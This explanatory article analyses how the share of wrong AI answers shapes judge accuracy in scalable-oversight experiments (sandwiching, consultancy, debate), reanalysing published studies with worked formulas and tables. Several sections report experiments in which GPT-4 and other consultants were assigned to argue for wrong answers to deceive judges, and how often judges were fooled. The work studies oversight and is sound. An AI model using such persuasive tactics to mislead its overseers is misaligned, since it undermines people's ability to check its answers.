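# How the share of wrong AI answers shapes the results of scalable oversight experiments

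## How oversight experiments are scored and why the share of wrong answers matters

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than whoever checks their work. Much of today's training relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards answers that get high ratings. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that once they can't, the process rewards a model merely for sounding truthful. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision, whether by labels, rewards or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

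Researchers study the problem on a small scale, using questions whose answers they already know. A stronger AI advises a judge, the weaker person or model that must decide which answer is correct. The main result is usually the judge's accuracy, the percentage of questions the judge gets right. Judges tend to do well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong, so their accuracy depends on the share of wrong AI answers in the study, which the researchers often set themselves.

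In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reviewed the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and called the results of debate experiments mixed. Debate between two AIs beat advice from a single AI when the judge could not see a text that the debaters had read, but it did not consistently beat a judge working alone when everyone had the same material. Those studies used different tasks, judges and rules, so the share of wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. But two studies of the same judge could reach different results just because the share of wrong answers differed.

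### The protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for who talks to the judge and what they argue for.

Sandwiching is an experimental design that can be used with many protocols. Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers find a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, then test whether the weaker group, with the model's help, can reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, the task is translation between English and French. Bilingual people set the standard, and people who barely know one of the languages try to reach it. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using exam and reading questions with known answers in place of live experts, and by letting participants chat with a finished model instead of training it.

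For the other protocols, suppose a judge must say why the captain in a short story turned the ship around. The two possible answers are that the engine failed, which is correct, and that the captain lost his nerve. Only the AI has read the story.

In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In assigned consultancy, the researchers pick the answer. They might toss a coin, get "lost his nerve", and tell the consultant to defend that answer, which it does by quoting a line about the captain's trembling hands. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give on its own. If it has understood the story, it tells the judge about the engine.

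"Open consultancy" has had two meanings. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias* that it first described a scheme in which the consultant was free to choose its answer and was trained to choose and justify answers that an evaluator would find convincing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, dropped the training and kept only the free choice of answer. Their broader meaning fits most of the experiments since.

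In debate, two AIs argue before the judge, each defending a different answer. One quotes the passage about the engine, the other quotes the passage about the trembling hands, and each attacks the other's reading. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In the ordinary version, the researchers assign both sides. In open debate, one AI, the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given anyway, and its opponent defends the other answer. If the protagonist has misread the story and answers "lost his nerve", the opponent argues for the engine.

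### One accuracy made of two

Call an item a model-right case if the answer that the AI gives or argues for is correct, and a model-wrong case if it is incorrect. Write R for the judge's accuracy on model-right cases, W for the judge's accuracy on model-wrong cases, and s for the share of model-wrong cases among all the items. Then

accuracy = (1 − s)R + sW.

This formula is a weighted average, so it holds exactly in every study that has both kinds of case. Accuracy is therefore linear in s. If R and W are percentages and stay constant, each extra percentage point of wrong cases changes accuracy by (W − R)/100 percentage points. A judge with R = 95% and W = 20% loses 0.75 percentage points of accuracy for each extra percentage point of wrong cases.

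When a question has only two possible answers, a judge who rejects the AI's wrong answer has found the right one, so W is 100% minus the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong AI answers that the judge endorses). With four options, as in many exam questions, a judge can reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one. When this happens, W is lower than the rate at which the judge catches the AI's errors.

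A judge who accepts every AI answer without checking has R = 100% and W = 0, and so scores 1 − s. This score is the deference baseline. If the AI gets one question in twenty wrong, the baseline is 95%.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give the mock name OpenTrust to a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% there. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues expect OpenTrust to beat any real protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong AI, even though it provides no oversight.

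A judge who does check beats the baseline only if

sW > (1 − s)(1 − R),

that is, if the errors put right outnumber the good answers thrown out. This is a demanding test when errors are rare. Out of 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, a judge with R = 95% and W = 60% corrects 30 errors and rejects about 48 good answers. The score is 93%, two points below that of the judge who checked nothing.

The careful judge can still be useful, because its 30 corrections may matter far more than its 48 mistaken rejections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make this argument for training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They argue that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. For a related reason, they avoid plain accuracy, which favours judges who default to one verdict, and use a measure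 that averages separate scores for the two verdicts.

### Where two protocols change places

Protocols that expose more errors often reject more correct answers too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for a person who checks an AI's claim piece by piece and accepts it only after enough checks have succeeded. Each additional check makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. In an invented example, a check exposes a false claim half the time and wrongly fails a true one 5% of the time. One check gives R = 95% and W = 50%. Requiring the claim to pass three independent checks gives R = 86% and W = 88%. Which protocol is better depends on the share of claims that are false.

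The same goes for any two protocols A and B where A does better on model-right cases and B on model-wrong ones. They have equal accuracy when

(1 − s)R_A + sW_A = (1 − s)R_B + sW_B.

Collecting terms gives (1 − s)(R_A − R_B) = s(W_B − W_A). A's advantage on right cases, weighted by how common they are, then exactly offsets B's advantage on wrong cases. Solving for s gives the crossover share:

s* = (R_A − R_B) / [(R_A − R_B) + (W_B − W_A)].

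Below s* protocol A has the higher accuracy, and above it protocol B does.

In an invented example, protocol A has R = 95% and W = 20%, while protocol B has R = 85% and W = 60%. A leads by 10 points on right cases and trails by 40 on wrong ones, so the crossover share is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%.

| Share of model-wrong cases (s) | Always defer | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
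| 10% | 90% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Two laboratories could run this comparison correctly, with the same protocols and judges, and reach opposite conclusions because they used different shares of wrong answers. A laboratory that used 10% would report that A wins by five points, while one that used 50% would report that B wins by fifteen.

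When 10% of the answers are wrong, A beats B, but accepting every answer (the deference column) beats both. With these numbers, all three lines happen to meet at 20%, so A is never the best of the three. In general, the share at which a protocol overtakes deference differs from the share at which A and B cross. It is (1 − R) / [(1 − R) + W], which is the crossover formula with "always defer" in place of A.

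Some pairs of protocols have no crossover. If one protocol is more accurate on both kinds of case, it is more accurate at every share of wrong answers, and the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, or divides by zero if the two lines are parallel. If the protocols tie on one kind of case and differ on the other, they meet only when every case is of the tied kind. A result is easiest to trust when one protocol is better on both kinds of case, because people can use it without knowing how often the AI errs.

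### Why so many studies use one half

Many consultancy experiments fix s at 50%. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy to compare it with debate, had their consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time so that each answer would start with even odds, as it does in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF and acknowledged that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran each question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and averaged the results, which gives a consultancy score of (R + W)/2 in the notation used here.

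An even split between right and wrong answers has two advantages. At s = 50%, the deference baseline is also 50%, no better than a coin toss between two answers, so a judge can't score well by just trusting the AI. Recchia and colleagues note that the even split also gives an experiment equal statistical power to detect differences on right and on wrong cases. A study with 500 questions and a 5% error rate, by contrast, would have only 25 wrong cases to estimate W from.

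The drawback is that the headline result describes an adviser who is wrong half the time, and few real advisers are that bad. When Kenton and colleagues recorded which answer their model would choose by itself, it was right on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions with images. The share of wrong answers, s, was therefore 12%, 16% and 29%.

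A reader also cannot convert a score measured with 50% wrong answers into a score at 12% without knowing R and W separately. Khan and colleagues report 54% accuracy for AI judges in consultancy, so R and W sum to 108 points. R could be 95% and W 13%, or R could be 60% and W 48%. If the AI were wrong on a tenth of the questions, the first pair would give a score of 87% and the second 59%.

### Debate has no wrong case of its own

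The identity does not apply directly to an ordinary assigned debate, because there is no single AI answer to call right or wrong. One side is assigned the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its formal definition, in which the two sides start from different answers, one of them correct. Neither side may switch, so the judge always has one correct and one incorrect answer to choose between at the end.

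Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues contrast debate with consultancy. Suppose two identical AIs debate, writing their arguments at the same time. If the AI under study switches from the true side to the false side, its opponent takes the true side, and the judge reads the same transcript as before. In consultancy, the same switch replaces everything the judge reads. A comparison of debate with assigned consultancy is therefore partly a comparison between always hearing both sides and hearing only the wrong side half the time, so it would be surprising if debate lost.

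So assigned debate yields a single accuracy, D, which stays put when researchers change how often a consultant has to defend the wrong answer. On a graph against s it is a horizontal line. Setting both R and W of protocol B to D reduces the crossover formula to

s* = (R − D) / (R − W),

where R and W now belong to the consultancy. Against a debate accuracy of 75%, the invented protocol A from the table would come out ahead as long as fewer than about 27% of its answers were wrong.

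That horizontal line is reliable only while the questions stay the same, because a judge may well find debates harder on the questions that the AI would get wrong. A debate experiment can check this by recording what the AI would have answered alone. Kenton and colleagues did this to obtain results for open debate without running new debates. In their existing transcripts, they labelled as protagonist whichever debater was defending the answer that the model gave when asked directly. The labels split D into an R and a W, so the same formula can be applied to open debate and open consultancy.

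Other protocols include cases with wrong answers from the start. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, one AI produces an answer and a second AI, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it, so both may endorse a mistake. Jiang and colleagues let their two AIs change their positions, so they can also converge on the wrong answer. In an assigned debate, the two AIs must argue for opposing answers, so they can't agree on a wrong one. This is convenient for an experiment but perhaps optimistic, because two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots.

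### Wrong in what way

Judges in two studies can face very different tasks even if the share of wrong answers is the same. A study's case mix is the share and kind of its model-wrong cases, and W depends on the kind.

It matters whether the AI's wrong answers are assigned or natural. An assigned error is a wrong answer that researchers told the AI to defend, while a natural error is one the AI gave by itself. There are reasons to expect either kind to be harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may argue badly for an answer it would not have given, especially after training that rewarded truthfulness, which would make assigned errors artificially easy to catch. But Bowman and colleagues value protocols such as debate for pushing even a well-behaved model to make the strongest case for a falsehood, which should make assigned errors harder to catch. Kenton and colleagues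 compared the two kinds in consultancy and found that judges were less accurate on natural errors. They suggest that questions the AI gets wrong are also harder than average for the judge, whereas assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike.

Errors also differ in how easily a judge can detect them. A judge can find a mistake in a sum by redoing it, but can't spot a wrong date for an obscure treaty without already knowing the right one. The AI's apparent confidence matters too. A judge is more likely to recheck an answer full of doubts than a confidently wrong answer, one that is incorrect although the model reports or shows high confidence. These properties need not go together. For example, a natural error can be hesitant but hard to detect, and an assigned error can be confident but easy to detect.

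In the identity, W is an average over all these kinds of error, weighted by how common each is in the study. A researcher can change W a lot by choosing different questions, even if s stays the same.

### What reweighting takes for granted

Once a study has reported R and W, anyone can reweight its results by putting another value of s into the identity and recomputing the overall accuracy. Using the new figure as a forecast requires two assumptions.

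One assumption is that R and W stay fixed as s changes. This may not hold even for a perfectly rational judge. Suppose the judge finds the evidence in a transcript three times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. If the judge knows that the AI errs half the time, the odds are three to one against the AI's answer, and the judge should reject it. If the AI errs one time in ten, the judge starts from odds of nine to one in favour of the answer. The same evidence lowers them to three to one in favour, so the judge should accept it. As errors become rarer, such a judge accepts more answers, both right and wrong, so R goes up and W goes down.

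For this ideal judge, reweighting underestimates overall accuracy, because the judge could have kept the old habits and changes them only for better ones. But it makes W look better than it would be, and W matters most if the purpose of oversight is to catch errors. Neither result is guaranteed for real judges, who may fail to notice that the AI has improved or come to trust it too much. Only experiments that vary how often the AI is wrong can show which happens. R and W are likely to change less if judges aren't told the error rate and see too few answers to learn it.

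The other assumption is that the wrong cases in the study resemble the wrong cases of interest. But s usually changes because the model has improved, and improvements do not remove errors at random. Suppose that a model answers 500 questions and gets 100 wrong. Of these errors, 50 are slips, of which the judge catches 80%, and 50 are subtle errors, of which the judge catches 10%. W is then 45%, and with R at 90%, overall accuracy is 81%. The next model avoids 45 of the slips and none of the subtle errors, so s falls from 20% to 11%. Reweighting with the old W predicts an accuracy of 85%. But the judge now catches only 9 of the 55 remaining errors, so W drops to 16% and the true accuracy is just under 82%. The judge catches each kind of error at the same rate as before, but it now misses 46 of 55 errors, compared with 55 of 100 under the old model.

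## Sandwiching with a chatbot: Bowman and colleagues, 2022

Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 because language models already seemed to have knowledge that their users could not reliably get out of them. GPT-3's training data contained more medical research than any doctor could read, but also outdated studies and bad advice from social media. An ordinary person who asked GPT-3 about an illness couldn't tell which of these an answer was based on. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on such cases while experts could still check the results.

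Bowman and colleagues describe the full procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model without help from experts, using any method they like, until they are convinced that it does the task well. In the outer loop, experts evaluate the result, and the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, before experts check the result.

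Their own experiment aimed only to find tasks that people do badly alone and better with a model's help, because a sandwiching study requires such tasks.

### The experiment

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied ten participants, five for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, which consists of four-option questions drawn largely from practice exams at high-school, undergraduate and professional level. The other used QuALITY, which consists of four-option questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly short stories. Reading one of these texts takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes. The MMLU questions had no time limit.

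The chatbot was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything. For QuALITY, the conversation began with the story, and the instructions suggested asking for quotations, a summary, or the best arguments for and against each option. Participants could also clear the chatbot's memory, which helped because it tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. The instructions warned that the chatbot alone would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

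Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it or any other resource. The interface showed the correct answer after every question. This departs from strict sandwiching, in which participants must judge for themselves whether their method works.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
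| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, the person and the model together scored higher than either did alone. They still led the model by about ten points when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step and kept the best of 20 attempts, but they scored well below the experts.

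These figures cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group who scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because a sandwiching study needs people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the chatbot doesn't help. Including them would have made the unaided averages about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

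### What the totals say about wrong answers

The paper does not split the pair's accuracy by whether the model's own answer was right, but the totals put limits on W. If the model's direct answer counts as the AI's answer, s is 42.8% on MMLU and 40.8% on QuALITY. W is lowest if the pair made no mistakes on the questions the model got right. On MMLU, those questions would account for 57.2 of the pair's 75.4 percentage points. The remaining 18.2 points must come from the 42.8% of questions the model got wrong, so W is at least 18.2/42.8, or 43%. The same calculation gives 43% for QuALITY.

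At the other extreme, W could be 100%, but R would then be only 57% on MMLU and 61% on QuALITY, and people are unlikely to do that badly when the model is right. An R of 90% is more plausible, and it would put W at 56% on MMLU and 58% on QuALITY.

Both possibilities fit the published totals, but they lead to opposite forecasts for a better model. Suppose the model were wrong on only 10% of the MMLU questions, so the deference baseline was 90%. Reweighting with R = 100% and W = 43% gives the pair a score of 94%, which is above the baseline. Reweighting with R = 90% and W = 56% gives 87%, which is below it, so the person would do better to accept every answer.

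Even the lower limit of 43% is rough. The model's score comes from the full question sets, while the pair's score comes from a random sample of 100 questions. On 100 questions, a model that averages 57% could easily score ten points higher or lower, which would move the limit for MMLU to 25% or 53%. The limit also depends on the prompting method. With the best one, it falls to 28% on MMLU and 30% on QuALITY.

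W also rises when people reach the right answer without catching a mistake. Bowman and colleagues observed that simple questioning strategies often led the chatbot to argue for the correct answer when a direct question would have produced a wrong one. People who draw out the right answer this way and simply believe it still raise W.

The same strategies could also fail. One question asked which leadership style got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The correct answer was "authoritarian". The participant followed good practice, clearing the chatbot's memory and asking about each option in a separate true-or-false question. The chatbot rejected authoritarian leadership and praised leaders who share decisions, so the participant chose "democratic". Repeated questioning exposes an error only if the model's answers vary, and here the chatbot made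 much the same mistake each time.

Such mistakes could also remain after a vote. The four participants' pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct, so the group was almost certain of a wrong answer on about 16 questions.

### Fewer messages before right answers

Recchia and colleagues, who later ran their own oversight experiments, obtained the transcripts to find out how the pairs had done so well. They also received transcripts from a replication with a stronger model.

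On MMLU, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one. The gap was wider in the replication, at 3.61 against 5.80. Accuracy in the original data was highest when participants sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where the averages were 4.53 and 4.54 in the original data, and 4.35 and 4.59 in the replication, a difference small enough to be chance.

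The MMLU difference is statistically significant in both datasets, but the tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. They assume that about 400 answers are independent, although the answers came from four people responding to the same 100 questions.

Recchia and colleagues infer that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. They don't claim that this explains the whole gain, but it could let a person and a model score higher together than either would alone, without the person evaluating what the model wrote.

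### How the rule produces a gain

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, a person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, getting 15 right by luck, for a score of 55. The model gets 24 of the 40 right and 36 of the other 60, for a score of 60. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 40 + 36 = 76, which is 21 points better than the person alone and 16 better than the model alone.

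The person has not detected any errors. The model would have got 16 of the known questions wrong, but the person never asked it those questions. The model also got 24 of the unknown questions wrong, and the person copied all 24 wrong answers. Even so, R is 100% and W is 16/40, or 40%.

Now let the model learn what the person knows, while its score on the other 60 questions stays at 36.

| Known questions the model gets right (of 40) | Model alone | Pair | Gain over model | W |
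|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60% | 76% | 16 points | 40% |
| 32 | 68% | 76% | 8 points | 25% |
| 36 | 72% | 76% | 4 points | 14% |
| 40 | 76% | 76% | none | 0% |

The gain comes entirely from questions that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, so it disappears when there are no such questions. Reweighting the top row's R and W to the bottom row's error rate of 24% would give a predicted score of 86% for the pair, which is ten points too high. If the person is also mistaken about two of the 40 "known" answers, the pair scores 74%, below the model alone. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage in the 2022 experiment to fade for the same reason as models' factual knowledge becomes more complete.

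### Does the rule fit the 2022 results?

We can check the rule against the published totals. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, an unaided score of 57.2% on four-option questions means they know 43% of the answers. If the model also does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't, copying it on the remaining 57% adds 32.6 points. The predicted total is 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that the real pairs scored.

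The rule also implies an R of 100% and a W of 43%, at the lower limit worked out above. So the MMLU result is about what one would expect if nobody had caught any errors.

The close match is partly luck. If the model tends to answer the same questions correctly as people do, the prediction drops. If people questioned the chatbot well enough to get the 65.6% that the best prompting method achieved, the prediction rises to 80%. The rule can explain the MMLU gain, but other explanations could fit just as well.

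The rule predicts 72% on QuALITY, almost five points less than the pairs achieved. It was unlikely to suit QuALITY, because few people can know the answer to a question about a story they haven't had time to read. Recchia and colleagues give this as the likely reason the QuALITY transcripts show no pattern. But participants did have the text, and one reported asking the chatbot for a supporting quotation and using it to check the answer. This is real checking, so QuALITY offers better evidence of oversight than MMLU, at least for people who have the source in front of them.

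### Harder questions, longer conversations

Another possible explanation for the message counts is that people questioned the chatbot carefully throughout but needed more messages on hard questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong. In that case, the longer conversations did not cause the errors.

Suppose that half the questions are easy, take three messages and end in a correct answer 90% of the time. The other half are hard, take seven messages and end in a correct answer 60% of the time. Correct answers then come after 4.6 messages on average and wrong ones after 6.2, similar to the real figures. This could happen even if the extra messages helped a lot, for example by raising accuracy on the hard questions from 40% after three messages to 60% after seven.

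Some of the evidence supports this reading. Even correct answers followed four or five messages, while someone who knew the answer would need none and someone who simply deferred would need one. Participants also told Bowman and colleagues that they had learned to trust the chatbot on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, which is a crude form of oversight. But a person can ask many questions and still accept whatever the chatbot concludes, as in the case of the 1939 experiment.

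Both things probably happened. All four participants answered the same questions, so comparing long and short conversations about a single question would hold difficulty constant. A more direct test would count how often participants gave an answer that contradicted the chatbot's last one.

### A larger test with newer models

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected data of this kind in *ChatBench*. In their main study, 650 crowd workers answered MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, alone and with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

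People alone averaged between 55% and 58% across the five subject sets, close to the unaided score on MMLU in 2022. Llama averaged 61% alone and 67% with people who used the chatbot from the start. Most of that gain came from moral reasoning, where people had a lot to contribute because they scored 79% alone and Llama scored 49%. GPT-4o, a stronger model, averaged 85% alone but only 75% with a person.

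Applied to each subject as above, the rule gives averages of 76% with Llama and 90% with GPT-4o, far higher than the real pairs achieved, so the rule by itself does not predict a loss. One reason for the gap is that people often failed to get the model's best answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly when given the full text. The chatbot had supplied the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had left out part of the question. The interface blocked copying and pasting. The model could therefore be wrong in conversation on a question counted as model-right.

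The reverse also happened. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong by itself but that the person answered correctly. In 49% of these conversations, the chatbot had given the right answer. An analyst who classified cases by the model's direct answer would wrongly count these as errors that people had corrected.

Chang and colleagues also report that people corrected Llama more often than GPT-4o. They measure this as the fraction of conversations in which the chatbot's last answer was wrong and the person still answered correctly. If the fraction is of all conversations, it corresponds to sW, not W, and it would be higher for the weaker model even if people caught the same proportion of errors from both.

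## Debate against an adviser who is wrong half the time: New York University, 2023

In the sandwiching experiments, the share of wrong answers depended on the chatbot's mistakes. Michael and colleagues instead fixed it at one half when they compared debate with consultancy at New York University in 2023. Their judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates between two people and 74% of consultations with one person. With a different share of wrong answers, this ten-point gap would be larger, smaller or reversed.

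*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from showing judges one written argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges were then right 72% of the time, compared with 75% without any arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

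### The experiment

Parrish's judges could skim the story for a few minutes, which may have left them little need for the arguments. The judges at New York University saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted from the story. The platform certified the quotations as genuine, so a debater could mislead by quoting selectively or misreading a passage, but not by inventing one.

The questions came from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used, but each offered only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one instead of the original four options. Most of the human debaters and judges came from the university's competitive debate team. They worked several hours a week for months and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The AI debater was GPT-4, prompted with the full story and examples of human debates.

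After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could ask questions, continue or stop. In a consultancy, the judge saw both answers and knew which one the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. The consultant could write as much per round as two debaters combined. A dishonest consultant (one defending the wrong answer) had to seem helpful, because refusing to answer questions would have looked suspicious.

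An example picked by hand by the researchers shows how an opposing debater can help the judge. In a story called "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the judge must say why. The correct answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the judge at first gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer by quoting Pashkov's remark that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge did not reach the correct answer.

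| Setting | Cases | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.04). Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) put the data in the university's public archive.

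Judges also earned a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each round. A judge who stopped at the start with 50% on each answer would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so by this measure consultancy was worse on average than no advice. The length penalty accounts for about 0.2 of the consultancy score. Most of the rest comes from judges who were confident and wrong, since a judge who puts 95% on the wrong answer scores about −4.3 before the penalty.

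### Honest and dishonest consultants

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so W is 60%. If exactly half of the 96 consultancies were dishonest, R must be about 88% to give an overall accuracy of 74%. Judges would then have been right in 42 of 48 honest consultancies and 29 of 48 dishonest ones. But random assignment may not have produced an even split. R would be 85% with 43 dishonest consultancies and 91% with 53.

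The AI consultants showed the opposite pattern. Judges were right in 74% of honest cases and 87% of dishonest ones.

GPT-4 was a poor advocate for either answer. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, out of the 500 allowed. GPT-4 quoted 169, and 26% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. An honest consultant who offers little evidence looks much like a dishonest one, which would explain the low R. Judges also learned to catch GPT-4 when it was dishonest by asking it to summarize the whole story or asking about the other answer, because its reply often revealed the truth. Michael and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may have made them worse at deception.

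Judges accepted the human consultant's answer in about 64% of cases but the AI's in only 43%. This greater suspicion lowers R and raises W. Judges may also have been better at telling honest from dishonest consultants when the consultant was an AI. If a judge accepted answers at random, R and W would add up to 100 points, however often the judge accepted. Here they add up to 148 points for human consultants and 161 for AI ones, although with so few cases this difference could be chance.

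### Other shares of wrong answers

If D is debate accuracy, consultancy and debate are equally accurate when the share of the consultant's answers that are wrong is (R − D) / (R − W). For human advisers, this crossover share is (88 − 84) / (88 − 60), or 14%, and consultancy beats debate if fewer than 14% of the answers are wrong. For AI advisers, it is (74 − 78) / (74 − 87), or 31%, and consultancy beats debate only if more than 31% are wrong.

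| Share of wrong answers | Always defer | Human consultancy | Human debate | AI consultancy | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 88% | 84% | 74% | 78% |
| 10% | 90% | 85% | 84% | 75% | 78% |
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 77% | 78% |
| 30% | 70% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 84% | 87% | 78% |

The directions differ because judges' accuracy in debate falls between their accuracy with an honest consultant and with a dishonest one. A skilled human consultant is convincing in both roles, so judges do better than in debate when the consultant is honest and worse when the consultant is lying. GPT-4 was unconvincing in both roles, so judges did worse than in debate when it was honest and better when it was lying.

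Human consultancy is never the best choice in the table. It does better than debate only when wrong answers are so rare that a judge would do even better by accepting every answer. Debate does better than accepting every answer once 16% of answers are wrong.

The effect of adviser skill also depends on the share of wrong answers. Michael and colleagues report that moving from AI to more skilled human advisers raised judge accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% but lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. They take this as a sign that debate will work better than consultancy as AI systems become more persuasive. But skill lowers accuracy in consultancy only if wrong answers are common enough. With 10% wrong answers, the same R and W give 75% for AI consultants and 85% for human ones. The two groups give equal accuracy at about 34%. More skilled consultants still deceive the judge more often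 when they are wrong. The human and AI advisers also differ in more than skill, since the human debaters had no training that made them reluctant to lie.

### How far to trust the crossovers

These crossover shares are rough because R and W each come from about 48 human or 38 AI consultancies. Human consultancy leads debate by four points on honest cases, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Debate could easily be better on those cases too, which would leave no crossover, or consultancy's lead could be much larger, which would put the crossover well above 14%.

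The AI crossover is even less certain. The 13-point difference between R and W is five judgements (33 of 38 correct versus 28 of 38). The evidence is stronger for wrong answers. Human debate beat dishonest human consultancy by 24 points, give or take 15, and judges caught dishonest AI consultants 27 points more often than dishonest human ones, give or take about 18.

Even these margins are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every case were independent, although the same judges and stories appear repeatedly. The researchers also collected all the consultancies and AI debates late in the project, when some participants had changed and others had more practice. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the main comparison was still statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.049).

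The types of mistake give some further support to debate. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used the available evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Better debaters and more patient judges could prevent many of the debate errors, whereas a better liar would make the consultancy errors more common. But a better liar could also be harder to refute in a debate, and the experiment can't show which side would gain more from extra skill. Even after months of practice, judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the debate questions, according to Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

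### When the AI lies badly

The group later tried the same comparison on computer programs. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Again the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, so it was wrong half the time on average.

With GPT-4 Turbo on fairly easy code, judges chose the correct answer in all ten consultancies but only eight of ten debates. In a second pilot, with Claude 3 Opus on harder code, they were correct in nine of ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. Ten cases per protocol are far too few to rank the two, but the pattern resembles the earlier GPT-4 result. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 88% when the consultant argued against it and 66% when the consultant argued for it.

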